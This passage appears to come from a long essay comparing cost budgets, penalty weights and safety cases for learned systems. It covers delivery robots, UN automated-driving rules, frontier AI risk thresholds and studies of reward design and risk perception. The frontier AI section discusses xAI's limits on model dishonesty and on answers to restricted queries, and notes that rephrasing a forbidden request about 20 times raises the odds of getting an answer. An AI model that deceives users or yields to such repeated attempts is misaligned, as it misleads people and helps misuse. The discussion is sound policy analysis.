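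A tail limit can lead a city to choose the more harmful robot. Suppose one robot has 20 unsafe steps in every episode, while another has 100 in 5% of episodes and none in the rest. The worst 10% of episodes average 20 unsafe steps for the first robot and 50 for the second, so a CVaR limit of 25 allows only the first. But the first robot has four times as many unsafe steps overall. It is the better choice only if each unsafe step does more than four times as much harm when it is part of a long run of them.

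The critics' argument is also much weaker when the budget is a small count of serious events. By Markov's inequality, an average budget of 0.005 contacts per trip means that at most one trip in 200 can have any contact, and at most one in 1,000 can have five or more. An average budget of 25 unsafe steps gives no such protection, because every episode could have 25 of them. Averages are therefore a reasonable way to limit collisions but a poor way to limit time spent too close to people, where long exposures may matter most.

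The exception is a fault that affects many robots at once. Trips are then no longer independent, and the fleet can behave like Erratic. An average of 50 contacts a day could mean 99 days with no contacts followed by one day with 5,000. A city could guard against this by adding a chance constraint on the daily total, such as requiring that no more than 0.1% of days have over 80 contacts.

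## The case for safety arguments instead of numerical limits

A city that sets a budget of 0.005 contacts per trip still has to decide whether to believe a company that promises to meet it. The company may have tested its robot only on dry summer afternoons, or only before the latest software update. Supporters of safety cases think regulators should focus on this problem. They want the company to explain its reasons in writing and let an independent reviewer look for mistakes. The explanation may include numbers, but the regulator accepts or rejects it as a whole.

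### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the delivery robot is acceptably safe for this town." Nobody can test that directly, so the company divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support. It also has to give an argument for why the evidence supports each claim. Part of the robot's safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
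|---|---|---|
| In dry weather, Steady makes about 0.004 contacts per trip | 80 contacts in 20,000 test trips | The test routes and hours match the planned service |
| On ice, it makes at most 0.014 contacts per trip | Braking tests on an ice rink | Most contacts happen because the robot stops too late |
| A bystander can always stop it | Tests of a button that cuts power to the motors | The button works whatever the trained policy does |
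| Updates won't make it more dangerous | Test records from earlier updates | The company repeats every test before each release |

A budget can define what "acceptably safe" means in the main claim. If the budget is 0.005 and one trip in ten is icy, the contact rate on ice, $x$, has to satisfy

$$0.9 \times 0.004 + 0.1\,x \;\le\; 0.005 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \le 0.014$$

The company therefore has to argue that contacts are at most 3.5 times as frequent on ice. Without the budget, it could have written that the robot copes well with ice. But a city that saw only the budget wouldn't know that the company's confidence is based partly on tests at an ice rink, where pedestrians don't step out from behind parked cars.

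The budget is also useful after launch. If the robots average 0.008 contacts per trip, at least one of the claims is wrong, and the company has to find out which.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The most ambitious use of safety cases for learned systems is in new United Nations rules for vehicles that can do all the driving themselves under specified conditions. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where regulators approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and has no legal force in a country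 until it is written into national rules.

Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet either. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July still calls the regulation a draft and gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, it will take effect around 30 January 2027, except in countries that object or opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

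Under both texts, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and must not pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case, using simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. Gardner (2026) writes in *UN automated driving regulation* that none of these methods is enough by itself.

Manufacturers must also run an audited *safety management system*, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the vehicle leaves service. Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the conditions the system was designed for. The rules assume that the software doesn't keep learning inside the vehicle,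 so regulators can assess a fixed policy.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft of the global regulation as having no quantitative performance requirements. The draft did require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, that is a budget of zero for collisions the vehicle causes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that no driving system could meet this requirement, because sensors get blocked and vehicles need distance to stop. The drafters therefore still faced an argument about how many collisions to allow, even though they had left out a number.

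The drafters left out numerical limits deliberately. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely on safety management, safety cases and monitoring more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives no reason. One likely reason is that regulators didn't know which figures to use. The carmakers' comments quote NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, as admitting that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". The rules also had to suit countries with very different legal systems, and Sidley notes that the framework leaves those countries some flexibility.

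Neither reason rules out a figure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, includes an indicative figure for deaths per hour of operation. Countries can also add their own detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said in January that its national regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. China published a mandatory standard in July, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027.

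### Which human driver?

Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in deciding what "competent and careful" means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a July 2026 proposal for official guidance that treats the phrase as a general concept and would have manufacturers explain how they apply it. They could compare the system with a model of a human driver or with a list of expected behaviors, and regulators wouldn't presume that either approach is better.

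The choice of comparison group can decide whether a system passes. Suppose bicycle couriers hit somebody on one trip in 100, but those who obey the speed limit and ignore their phones do so on only one trip in 400. Steady, which has a contact on one trip in 200, is safer than the average courier but twice as dangerous as the careful ones. The phrase "competent and careful" seems to describe the second group, but the company could reply that those couriers worked on quieter streets, and a regulator would have to examine the data to judge whether the comparison was fair. A resident who read only that the robot was "as safe as a competent and careful courier" couldn't tell which group the company had used, whereas a budget of 0.0025 contacts per trip would remove the ambiguity.

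Consumer advocates and carmakers both criticized the standard when NHTSA asked for comments. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers and the regulator could both apply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft did not define the human baseline or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. It suggested relying on "the absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers develop better measures. That criterion is no easier to measure, though it may be easier to defend in an American court because the law already uses the term.

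### Who checks the safety case

A safety case also needs a competent reviewer. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough. This risk is particularly high in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes after the vehicles are sold.

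The carmakers say in their comments that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft required. The draft asked for an independent review, but it didn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. It also required manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but didn't specify how many scenarios would be enough. The carmakers have an interest in lighter supervision, and they recommend auditing documents instead of requiring approval before sale. But their complaint about capacity is a serious problem for anyone who wants regulators to judge safety arguments.

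The drafters are still working on the details. In September 2026 Britain submitted a list of mismatches in Regulation No. 185, including requirements that no assessment provision covers and the reverse. The guidance is due for adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A second phase, which will revisit safety cases and reporting, is due to produce proposals by January 2029.

That phase will also consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. In October, Japan told the drafting group that it is hard to see why such a system makes a decision, reproduce its behavior or trace the cause of a crash. This weakens one of the main advantages of safety cases. An engineer working with conventional software can point to the rule that makes the car brake for pedestrians and argue that it always applies. A trained policy may have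 no such rule, so the argument depends much more on test results. The regulator is then close to comparing a measured rate with a budget, even if the budget is unwritten.

Crash reports could supply that rate, but only if they include the distance driven. Twelve collisions would be alarming after 100,000 miles but impressive after 100 million. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require mileage reporting because crash counts alone don't show how safe a system is.

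The public may never see the full safety case. It reveals how a company designs and tests its product, so carmakers want reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements and, where appropriate, everyone else to receive a redacted version. A budget is short enough to print on the side of a robot, but most residents wouldn't have time to read a full safety case even if the company published it.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

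Developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, face a harder version of the same choice. The harms that worry them most, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon, are too rare and severe to count the way a city counts contacts.

Many of these companies instead set *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. A company might, for example, test whether a model gives substantial help to a novice trying to make a known pathogen. Below the threshold, the safety case can be short, because the company can argue that the model can't cause the harm. Above it, the company needs a different argument, such as that its safeguards would prevent misuse.

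In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the likelihood or severity of harm. A risk threshold might forbid a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This is close to a cost budget. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about harm and not about capabilities for their own sake, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly. They think regulators should eventually set them.

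Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, that companies start from an explicit risk tolerance, preferably a number. The company would translate it into measurable indicators of how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. An invented example shows how this could be done. Suppose a company tolerates 0.01 additional successful attacks per year. It estimates that ten groups will try each year and that the model, without safeguards, would raise each group's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. That would add 0.05 attacks per year. If the safeguards stop a fraction $s$ of these, the company needs

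$$10 \times 0.005 \times (1-s) \;\le\; 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \ge 0.8$$

So the safeguards must stop at least 80% of the additional attacks. But nobody knows how many groups will try. If 100 groups try instead of ten, the safeguards must stop 98%. A company whose safeguards stop 85% could release the model under the first estimate but not under the second, so it would have a strong incentive to believe the first.

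In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the frameworks set quantitative risk tolerances. The scorers included Campos and other supporters of explicit tolerances, so the low scores partly reflect disagreement about method. But a company that followed the advice of Koessler and colleagues would still have needed a risk threshold to inform its capability thresholds, and few had published one.

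The AI company xAI did publish some numerical limits. Its August 2025 risk management framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before deployment. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

xAI's limits on dishonesty and on answers to forbidden requests work like budgets, and their main advantage is that outsiders can easily criticize them. Anyone can see that a model could be dishonest in 49% of the test cases and still pass, and can ask xAI why. A promise only to make models "appropriately honest" would be harder to criticize. The limit on answers is less informative because it doesn't cap the resulting harm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 phrasings of a forbidden request would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

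### Written to fit the conclusion, or invented to fit the form

Safety cases have failed badly in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she recommended asking them to show how it could be unsafe.

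Supporters of safety cases reply that critics can at least challenge a written argument. A reviewer of the robot's safety case can object that an ice rink has no parked cars. The company may have made the same mistake in calculating the figure 0.005, but a reviewer who receives only the figure can't detect it. Supporters also point out that numbers can be invented too. If an official form has a box for "expected attacks per year", every company will enter a number, even if it has no basis for an estimate.

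Both criticisms are right, but they apply to different systems. If a robot makes thousands of trips a day, the city can soon check its budget by counting incidents, which would expose an invented figure. The safety case for the robot is most useful for what the count leaves out, such as ice and software updates. For a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, counting would come too late. A figure of 0.01 attacks per year is then no more reliable than the estimate of how many groups will try, and a regulator should require the company to publish that estimate with the result.

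## Whether people can choose a budget meaningfully

How much a budget means depends on whether the person who sets it *understands* it, can *predict* its effects, and makes a *stable* choice. A councillor who writes 0.005 for the delivery robot should know that this means one contact in 200 trips on average. The councillor should also be able to foresee that the company will run Steady, and that deliveries will earn 8 points per trip instead of the 9 that Fast would earn. A week later, the councillor shouldn't write 0.05 because someone worded the question differently.

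Clearer wording can often fix failures of understanding, such as mistaking an average for a promise about every trip. Failures of prediction and stability are harder to fix, and the evidence on them comes mostly from specialists who set thresholds and weights, and from surveys about very small risks.

### How researchers pick their thresholds

Roy and colleagues favor budgets but admit that a threshold can be difficult to set by intuition alone. Their example is *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced the FOCOPS algorithm and tested it on six simulated walking robots with speed limits. The paper based each robot's cost budget on half the speed the robot reached after training for a million steps with no limit. The budgets ranged from 20.14 for a humanoid to 151.99 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah.

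Nobody had decided that 151.99 was safe, however precise the figure looks. If the researchers had trained the unlimited robot for longer, it would probably have run faster, and the limit would have gone up with it.

Other researchers adjust the budget to the difficulty of the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used budgets from 5 to 40 for six simulated robot tasks, then tried a budget of 20 for all of them. The table shows the rewards for PPO-Lagrangian.

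| Task | Usual budget | Reward at usual budget | Reward at a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal (navigation) | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push (navigation) | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button (navigation) | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Li and colleagues write that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero, although PPO-Lagrangian kept 38% and 29% of its reward. On the running tasks, cost rose about fourfold, to around 20 per episode, while reward rose by only 1% to 7%. Someone who had picked a budget of 20 for every task because it sounded reasonable would have lost most of the reward on Push and Button and let three other robots exceed the speed limit for almost no added reward.

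Adjusting the budget to the task's difficulty makes sense in a benchmark, because a limit that is trivial or impossible to meet is little use for comparing algorithms. But the resulting budgets are poor guides to what people want. The Button robot is allowed to collide with things twice as often as the Goal robot because its task is harder, not because anyone thinks its collisions matter less.

Knox and colleagues make a similar complaint about penalty weights. They argue that, in principle, designers shouldn't change the statement of a problem to suit one attempt at solving it, unless they watch the trained system and realize that they had misunderstood what they wanted. This exception covers a city that sees how slow deliveries would be at one contact in 1,000 trips and decides that one in 200 is a better balance, but not a city that chooses one in 200 because training kept failing at anything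 stricter. Both cities would publish 0.005, so residents would also need to know the reason for the choice.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that choosing a positive threshold confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the training algorithm. They would set the threshold at zero where any violation would be catastrophic.

A budget of zero is easy to understand, and wording is unlikely to change people's minds about it. But it is a poor guide to how the trained system will behave. Wagner and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a hard version of the Goal task with a target of zero. The policy from their own algorithm had no violations in 68% of episodes and an average cost of 18. The safest of the ten other algorithms had no violations in 88% of episodes, but its reward was negative. Raising the other algorithms' limit to 15 made them less safe on the easier tasks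 without much gain in reward, while on the harder tasks reward rose modestly.

Their algorithm also replaces the threshold with another number. Each training update has to aim for at least 75% of the largest cost reduction available at that point. Outsiders would learn no more about safety from this 75% than from a penalty weight.

### Eleven practitioners and a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. They adjusted the weights until satisfied, and after each change they saw how the new reward function scored the clips. Six also saw an overall score for how well their weights agreed with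 the expert. The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final weights.

The weights for crashing ranged from −1,000 to +20, where a positive weight rewards crashes. Six of the participants illustrate how little we can infer from these weights.

| Saw agreement score? | Crash weight | Safe-landing weight | Adjustments made | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −10 | 10 | 8 | 0% |
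| Yes | −10 | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| Yes | −25 | 78 | 80 | 100% |
| No | −1,000 | 1,000 | 86 | 99% |
| Yes | −50 | 10,000 | 89 | 99% |
| No | 20 | 100 | 79 | 0% |

Dividing the crash weight by the landing weight removes differences in scale, but the resulting ratios still don't correspond to the landers' behavior. One participant set the crash penalty equal to the landing bonus and another set it 200 times smaller than the bonus, yet both landers reached the pad 99% of the time.

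The first two participants in the table chose the same weights for crashing, landing safely, approaching the pad and touching the ground with the legs. Their weights for speed, tilt and engine use differed. These weights look minor, but one participant's lander always reached the pad and the other's never did. A reader would have needed all the other weights, and probably a training run, to predict the effect of the crash penalty.

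Participants who saw the agreement score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for those who didn't. One of the five participants who didn't see the score made all of that group's successful landings. Those who saw it reported a workload about 30% lower, but they still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others.

The study was small and measured landing accuracy, not crash rates. Participants also had to finish choosing their weights before seeing a lander trained on them, which would make the effect of any setting hard to predict. The study shows that weights are hard to choose, but it doesn't show that budgets are easier, because nobody set one.

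### Where the difficulty with weights comes from

People may struggle with weights because they don't know what they want, or because they can't turn what they want into numbers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) removed the first difficulty by showing participants the path the robot should take. Thirty people recruited online set weights for moving across grids with different terrains. Another 60 set weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table.

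Each participant chose weights in two ways. In one, they looked for a single set that produced the right path in every environment. In the other, they set separate weights for each environment, and an algorithm combined them. Setting them separately took 51% less time on average. With the combined weights, the robot also lost 70% less of the reward it could have earned in new environments.

The participants already knew the right answer, so the hard part was turning it into weights that worked in every grid. In further tests, working on each grid separately helped most when each grid contained three or four of the five terrains. When every grid contained all five, the two methods performed about the same, because people had to balance all the terrains at once either way.

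A budget avoids this translation, but it still has to suit every environment. The uniform budget of 20 was too loose for running and too tight for pressing buttons.

Results aren't always this sensitive to the weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated human arm movements. When the simulation left out physical effort, weights on distance from the target could differ by a factor of 1,000 with little effect on the result. In a tracking task, any bonus from 0.125 to 1 worked well. The study concludes that designers don't have to find one exact set of weights. This makes weights easier to choose but harder to interpret, because very different weights can produce nearly the same result.

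Even researchers who study weights tend to judge them by counting violations. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks. The researchers had no correct reward to compare these with, so they counted seven kinds of violations, including collisions and driving off the track.

Engineers may soon do much less of this tuning by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the reward after seeing the result. These systems also need trial and error. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. But software can make 50 adjustments more easily than a person can.

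If software finds the weights, it matters less that people have difficulty choosing them. Their main remaining job is to state the target, which favors budgets as long as they remember to limit the right things. In the same study, a simulated robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A limit on force would have ruled this out.

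### Weights that ignore the range of outcomes

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ on several features, have studied weights for much longer. They often score each feature from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then ask how much each feature should count. The right weight for a feature depends on how far apart the worst and best options are on it. Safety should count for a lot if the options range from one contact in ten trips to one in 1,000, and for much less if they are all nearly equally safe.

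*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber, 1993) found that people didn't adjust the weights they gave to features enough when the range of outcomes changed. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Gregory Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for these weights. People adjusted least when they rated how important each feature was, and most when they said how much of one feature they would give up for another.

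Suppose a councillor always weights safety at 70% and reward at 30%. With all four delivery policies available, the safety and reward scores each range from 0 to 1, as follows.

| Policy | Safety score | Reward score | Total with all four policies | Total with only Slow and Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Steady | 0.96 | 0.57 | **0.84** | 0.30 |
| Fast | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 | – |
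| Reckless | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | – |

Steady wins at first. If the company then withdraws Fast and Reckless, Steady becomes the worst remaining policy for safety and the best for reward, so its safety score becomes 0 and its reward score becomes 1. The same weights now select Slow, although neither policy has changed. A budget of 0.005 would select Steady both times.

Penalty weights in reinforcement learning multiply the number of contacts directly, so they don't necessarily have this problem. They do have it if engineers rescale costs to run from 0 to 1, or choose a weight by how important safety feels. Budgets may have a similar weakness. A councillor who sees policies with between 1 and 100 contacts per 1,000 trips might pick a budget in the middle, and a lower one if Reckless weren't on the list.

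### Telling tiny probabilities apart

A budget for serious harm is usually a very small number, and people may react in much the same way to very small numbers of different sizes. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a chemical plant that might release a deadly gas. The stated chance of death was 1 in 100,000 for one group, 1 in a million for another and 1 in 10 million for a third. The groups judged the plant about equally risky, although the highest probability was 100 times the lowest.

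The delivery robots' risks cover the same range. If one contact in 10,000 is fatal, the chance that a trip kills someone is 1 in 100,000 for Reckless and 1 in 10 million for Slow. If a city asked each resident whether only one of these figures was acceptable, it might get similar answers for the most dangerous robot and the safest.

Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge such differences. Describing other risky situations from different points on the probability scale helped people compare the plant with dangers they already had a feel for. A city could similarly describe the couriers that the robots would replace.

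Changing the unit of the budget could also help. People can see the difference between ten deaths a year from Reckless and one every ten years from Slow, even if they have no feeling for 1 in 10 million. This is a reason to use budgets that count events over a whole fleet and a full year, at least when the harm is severe.

Prices have the same problem, because the surveys used to estimate them are about equally small risks. If someone would pay nearly the same amount for a risk reduction ten times as large, the value of life calculated from the larger reduction is almost ten times lower.

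### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Surveys about self-driving cars come closest to asking the public for a budget. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of various frequencies, either from self-driving cars or from human drivers. The researchers then worked out how the share of people who accepted a risk changed with its frequency.

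They derived two standards from the answers. Self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them as much. But half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than the current estimated risk from traffic.

A city would make very different choices depending on which standard it used. If bicycle couriers hit somebody on one trip in 100, requiring robots to be four to five times as safe sets a budget of 0.002 to 0.0025 contacts per trip, which only the Slow policy meets. Requiring them to be 100 times as safe sets a budget of 0.0001, which none of the four policies meets.

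The survey also found that each tenfold reduction in risk raised acceptance by roughly the same number of percentage points, so there was no level of risk at which the public as a whole switched from "unsafe" to "safe enough". Officials still had to decide how many people's acceptance they needed. Respondents reacted to a risk that the researchers had written down, and the researchers calculated the standards afterwards, so the respondents didn't choose a budget themselves.

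Michael Nees (2019), in *Safer than the Average Human Driver (Who Is Less Safe than Me)?*, surveyed American drivers. Most rated themselves as safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to drive more safely than they did before they would feel reasonably safe in it, buy one or allow such cars on public roads. A car that was only safer than the average human driver would therefore fall short of what they wanted.

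Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reached a similar conclusion in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), based on three studies with a total of 4,566 participants. People were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. The researchers attribute this partly to people's belief that they drive better than average and partly to a general distrust of algorithms. Attempts to correct these biases had little effect.

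In all of these studies, people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, but how much safer varies between studies. Some of this variation is reasonable, because buying a self-driving car and allowing other people's on the road are different decisions. A careful driver who would be less safe in an average self-driving car has good reason not to buy one, but could still support allowing them because they would replace worse drivers. A regulator who wanted to base a budget on public opinion would first have to choose which question to ask, and that choice could change the budget by a large factor.

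### Labeling episodes instead of choosing numbers

People might find it easier to recognize unsafe behavior than to set a limit on it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, had an evaluator label short stretches of a robot's behavior as safe or unsafe, and trained a cost function on the labels. They prefer yes-or-no answers because earlier research found that people are less consistent when they give numbers. Evaluators mark a stretch as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment, so they don't have to judge how many unsafe moments are too many. But Chirra and colleagues assume that someone has already set the budget, so their method helps people define harm but not decide how much of it to allow.

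Li and colleagues try to learn the limit as well. They use labels that indicate whether a whole episode was within the limit and which of two episodes was safer. On the Goal task, their method ended at an average cost of 18.5, just under the hidden limit of 20, while a standard method for learning from the same kind of labels ended at 27.0.

However, a program rather than a person chose those labels, comparing each episode's true cost with the limit and answering up to 20,000 queries per task. To give the same labels, a person would have had to repeatedly accept episodes with 20 collisions and reject those with 21. When Li and colleagues made 30% of the labels wrong, their learned costs became about five times less accurate by their own measure, and no better than those of the standard method.

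Some harm is also hard to see. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 for simple manipulation but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. Contact force doesn't show up well on video. Someone judging the itch-scratching robot by eye could have approved it, but a force sensor and a limit would have caught the problem.

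### An experiment that would compare budgets with weights

No published experiment seems to have asked one group of people to set a budget and a comparable group to set a penalty weight for the same system. This wouldn't be difficult to do, since researchers could train several hundred delivery policies in advance and immediately match any budget or weight to one of them. Using only four policies would make people's choices look more stable than they are, because a wide range of weights selects the same policy, Steady.

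The researchers would randomly assign engineers and residents to set either a budget, a raw penalty weight or a price in dollars per contact. The price group matters because economists who favor explicit prices don't defend raw weights. Everyone would get the same information and number of attempts.

To test how well participants predict the results of their choices, researchers would first have them choose on behalf of someone else, as practitioners did in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), so that everybody had the same goal. Participants would then estimate the number of contacts and the speed of deliveries before seeing the result. Researchers would ask about both because the budget group could win on contacts by repeating the budget it had chosen, but would have no such advantage on delivery speed.

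Participants would then choose for themselves, and choose again two weeks later with something irrelevant changed. The researchers might double the reward units, withdraw the most dangerous policies, or state the harm per year instead of per trip. They would compare the contact rates of the resulting policies. A separate group would see only the chosen number and its definition, and estimate how many people the robots would hit in a year.

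Budgets would almost certainly do better on this last test, because the answer can be calculated from the budget and the number of trips. Stability is much harder to predict. If the budget group's choices varied as much as the answers about self-driving cars do, residents could easily understand the number but would learn little from it about how much harm anyone had meant to accept.

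## Why public rules cap harm more readily than they price it

A city that sets a budget of 0.005 contacts per trip will probably have to explain why the budget isn't stricter. If it instead sets a price of $1,420 per contact, it may also have to explain why it put a price on hitting people at all. Steady is selected under either figure, so an economist could call the objection to pricing a mistake. Psychologists have studied why people object, but regulators also have practical reasons to prefer limits.

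### Taboo trade-offs

A *taboo trade-off* is a comparison or exchange that violates people's deep convictions about what may be traded for what, such as selling a vote or pricing a child's life. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that such comparisons are hard to make and also seem to damage the thing compared, because a parent who works out what a child is worth has stopped behaving like a parent.

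One explanation for the taboo on pricing certain things distinguishes four ways of organizing relationships: sharing, rank, equal exchange and market pricing. People accept each one where they think it belongs, but take offense when someone applies market prices to things they expect a community to share or protect, such as basic needs and human bodies.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 127 students from campus political groups about five ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine forbidden or contested ones, such as organs, votes and adoption rights. They combined anger, harsh judgments of character and a wish to punish into an outrage score, which averaged 4.48 for the forbidden or contested purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians barely objected to either kind, so the taboo depends partly on politics,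 although the study included only 12 of them.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the other, the only available liver could save either Johnny or another boy. The director decided either quickly and easily or after long, difficult thought. The table shows average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

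| Alternative to saving Johnny | Director's choice | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending $1 million on the hospital | Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spending $1 million on the hospital | The hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saving another boy | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saving another boy | The other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

A director who saved Johnny after agonizing over the $1 million cost provoked more than twice as much outrage as one who saved him at once. When the alternative was saving another child, deliberating for longer made the director look better. But the $1 million might also have saved lives, by buying better equipment and attracting better doctors. People's reactions therefore depend on how the alternative is described as well as on what is at stake.

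The experiment is weaker evidence about safety limits. Johnny is a particular child in immediate danger, whereas a collision budget protects strangers from small risks. Participants also didn't judge a director who followed a fixed rule, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted a cap that led to the same decision.

Researchers later found similar reactions in other settings. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported that Israelis and Palestinians who considered an issue sacred reacted more angrily to a proposed peace deal if it included money. In 2018, Caspar Chorus and colleagues found an aversion to taboo trade-offs among people choosing between transport policies that differed in taxes, travel times and casualties. Both studies support the general idea, but neither repeated the hospital experiment.

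### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known real case began in 1972, when a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning Richard Grimshaw, who was 13. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The award was later cut to $3.5 million. In the popular version of the story, Ford had calculated that compensating burn victims would be cheaper than spending $11 per car to fix the Pinto.

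Ford wrote a cost–benefit analysis that included an $11 modification. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that the analysis was about fires after rollovers, not rear impacts, and that Ford prepared it in response to an expected government safety rule. The analysis covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the industry, not just Pintos. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, had made many of these corrections in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*.

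Ford estimated costs of $137.5 million and benefits of $49.6 million, using a value of $200,000 per death. Viscusi writes that Ford took this value from typical court awards, while Schwartz traced it to NHTSA, the road safety regulator that would receive the analysis. The value was far below what economists would now use. Ford assumed that the modification would prevent 180 deaths, so a value of $700,000 per death would have made the benefits exceed the costs.

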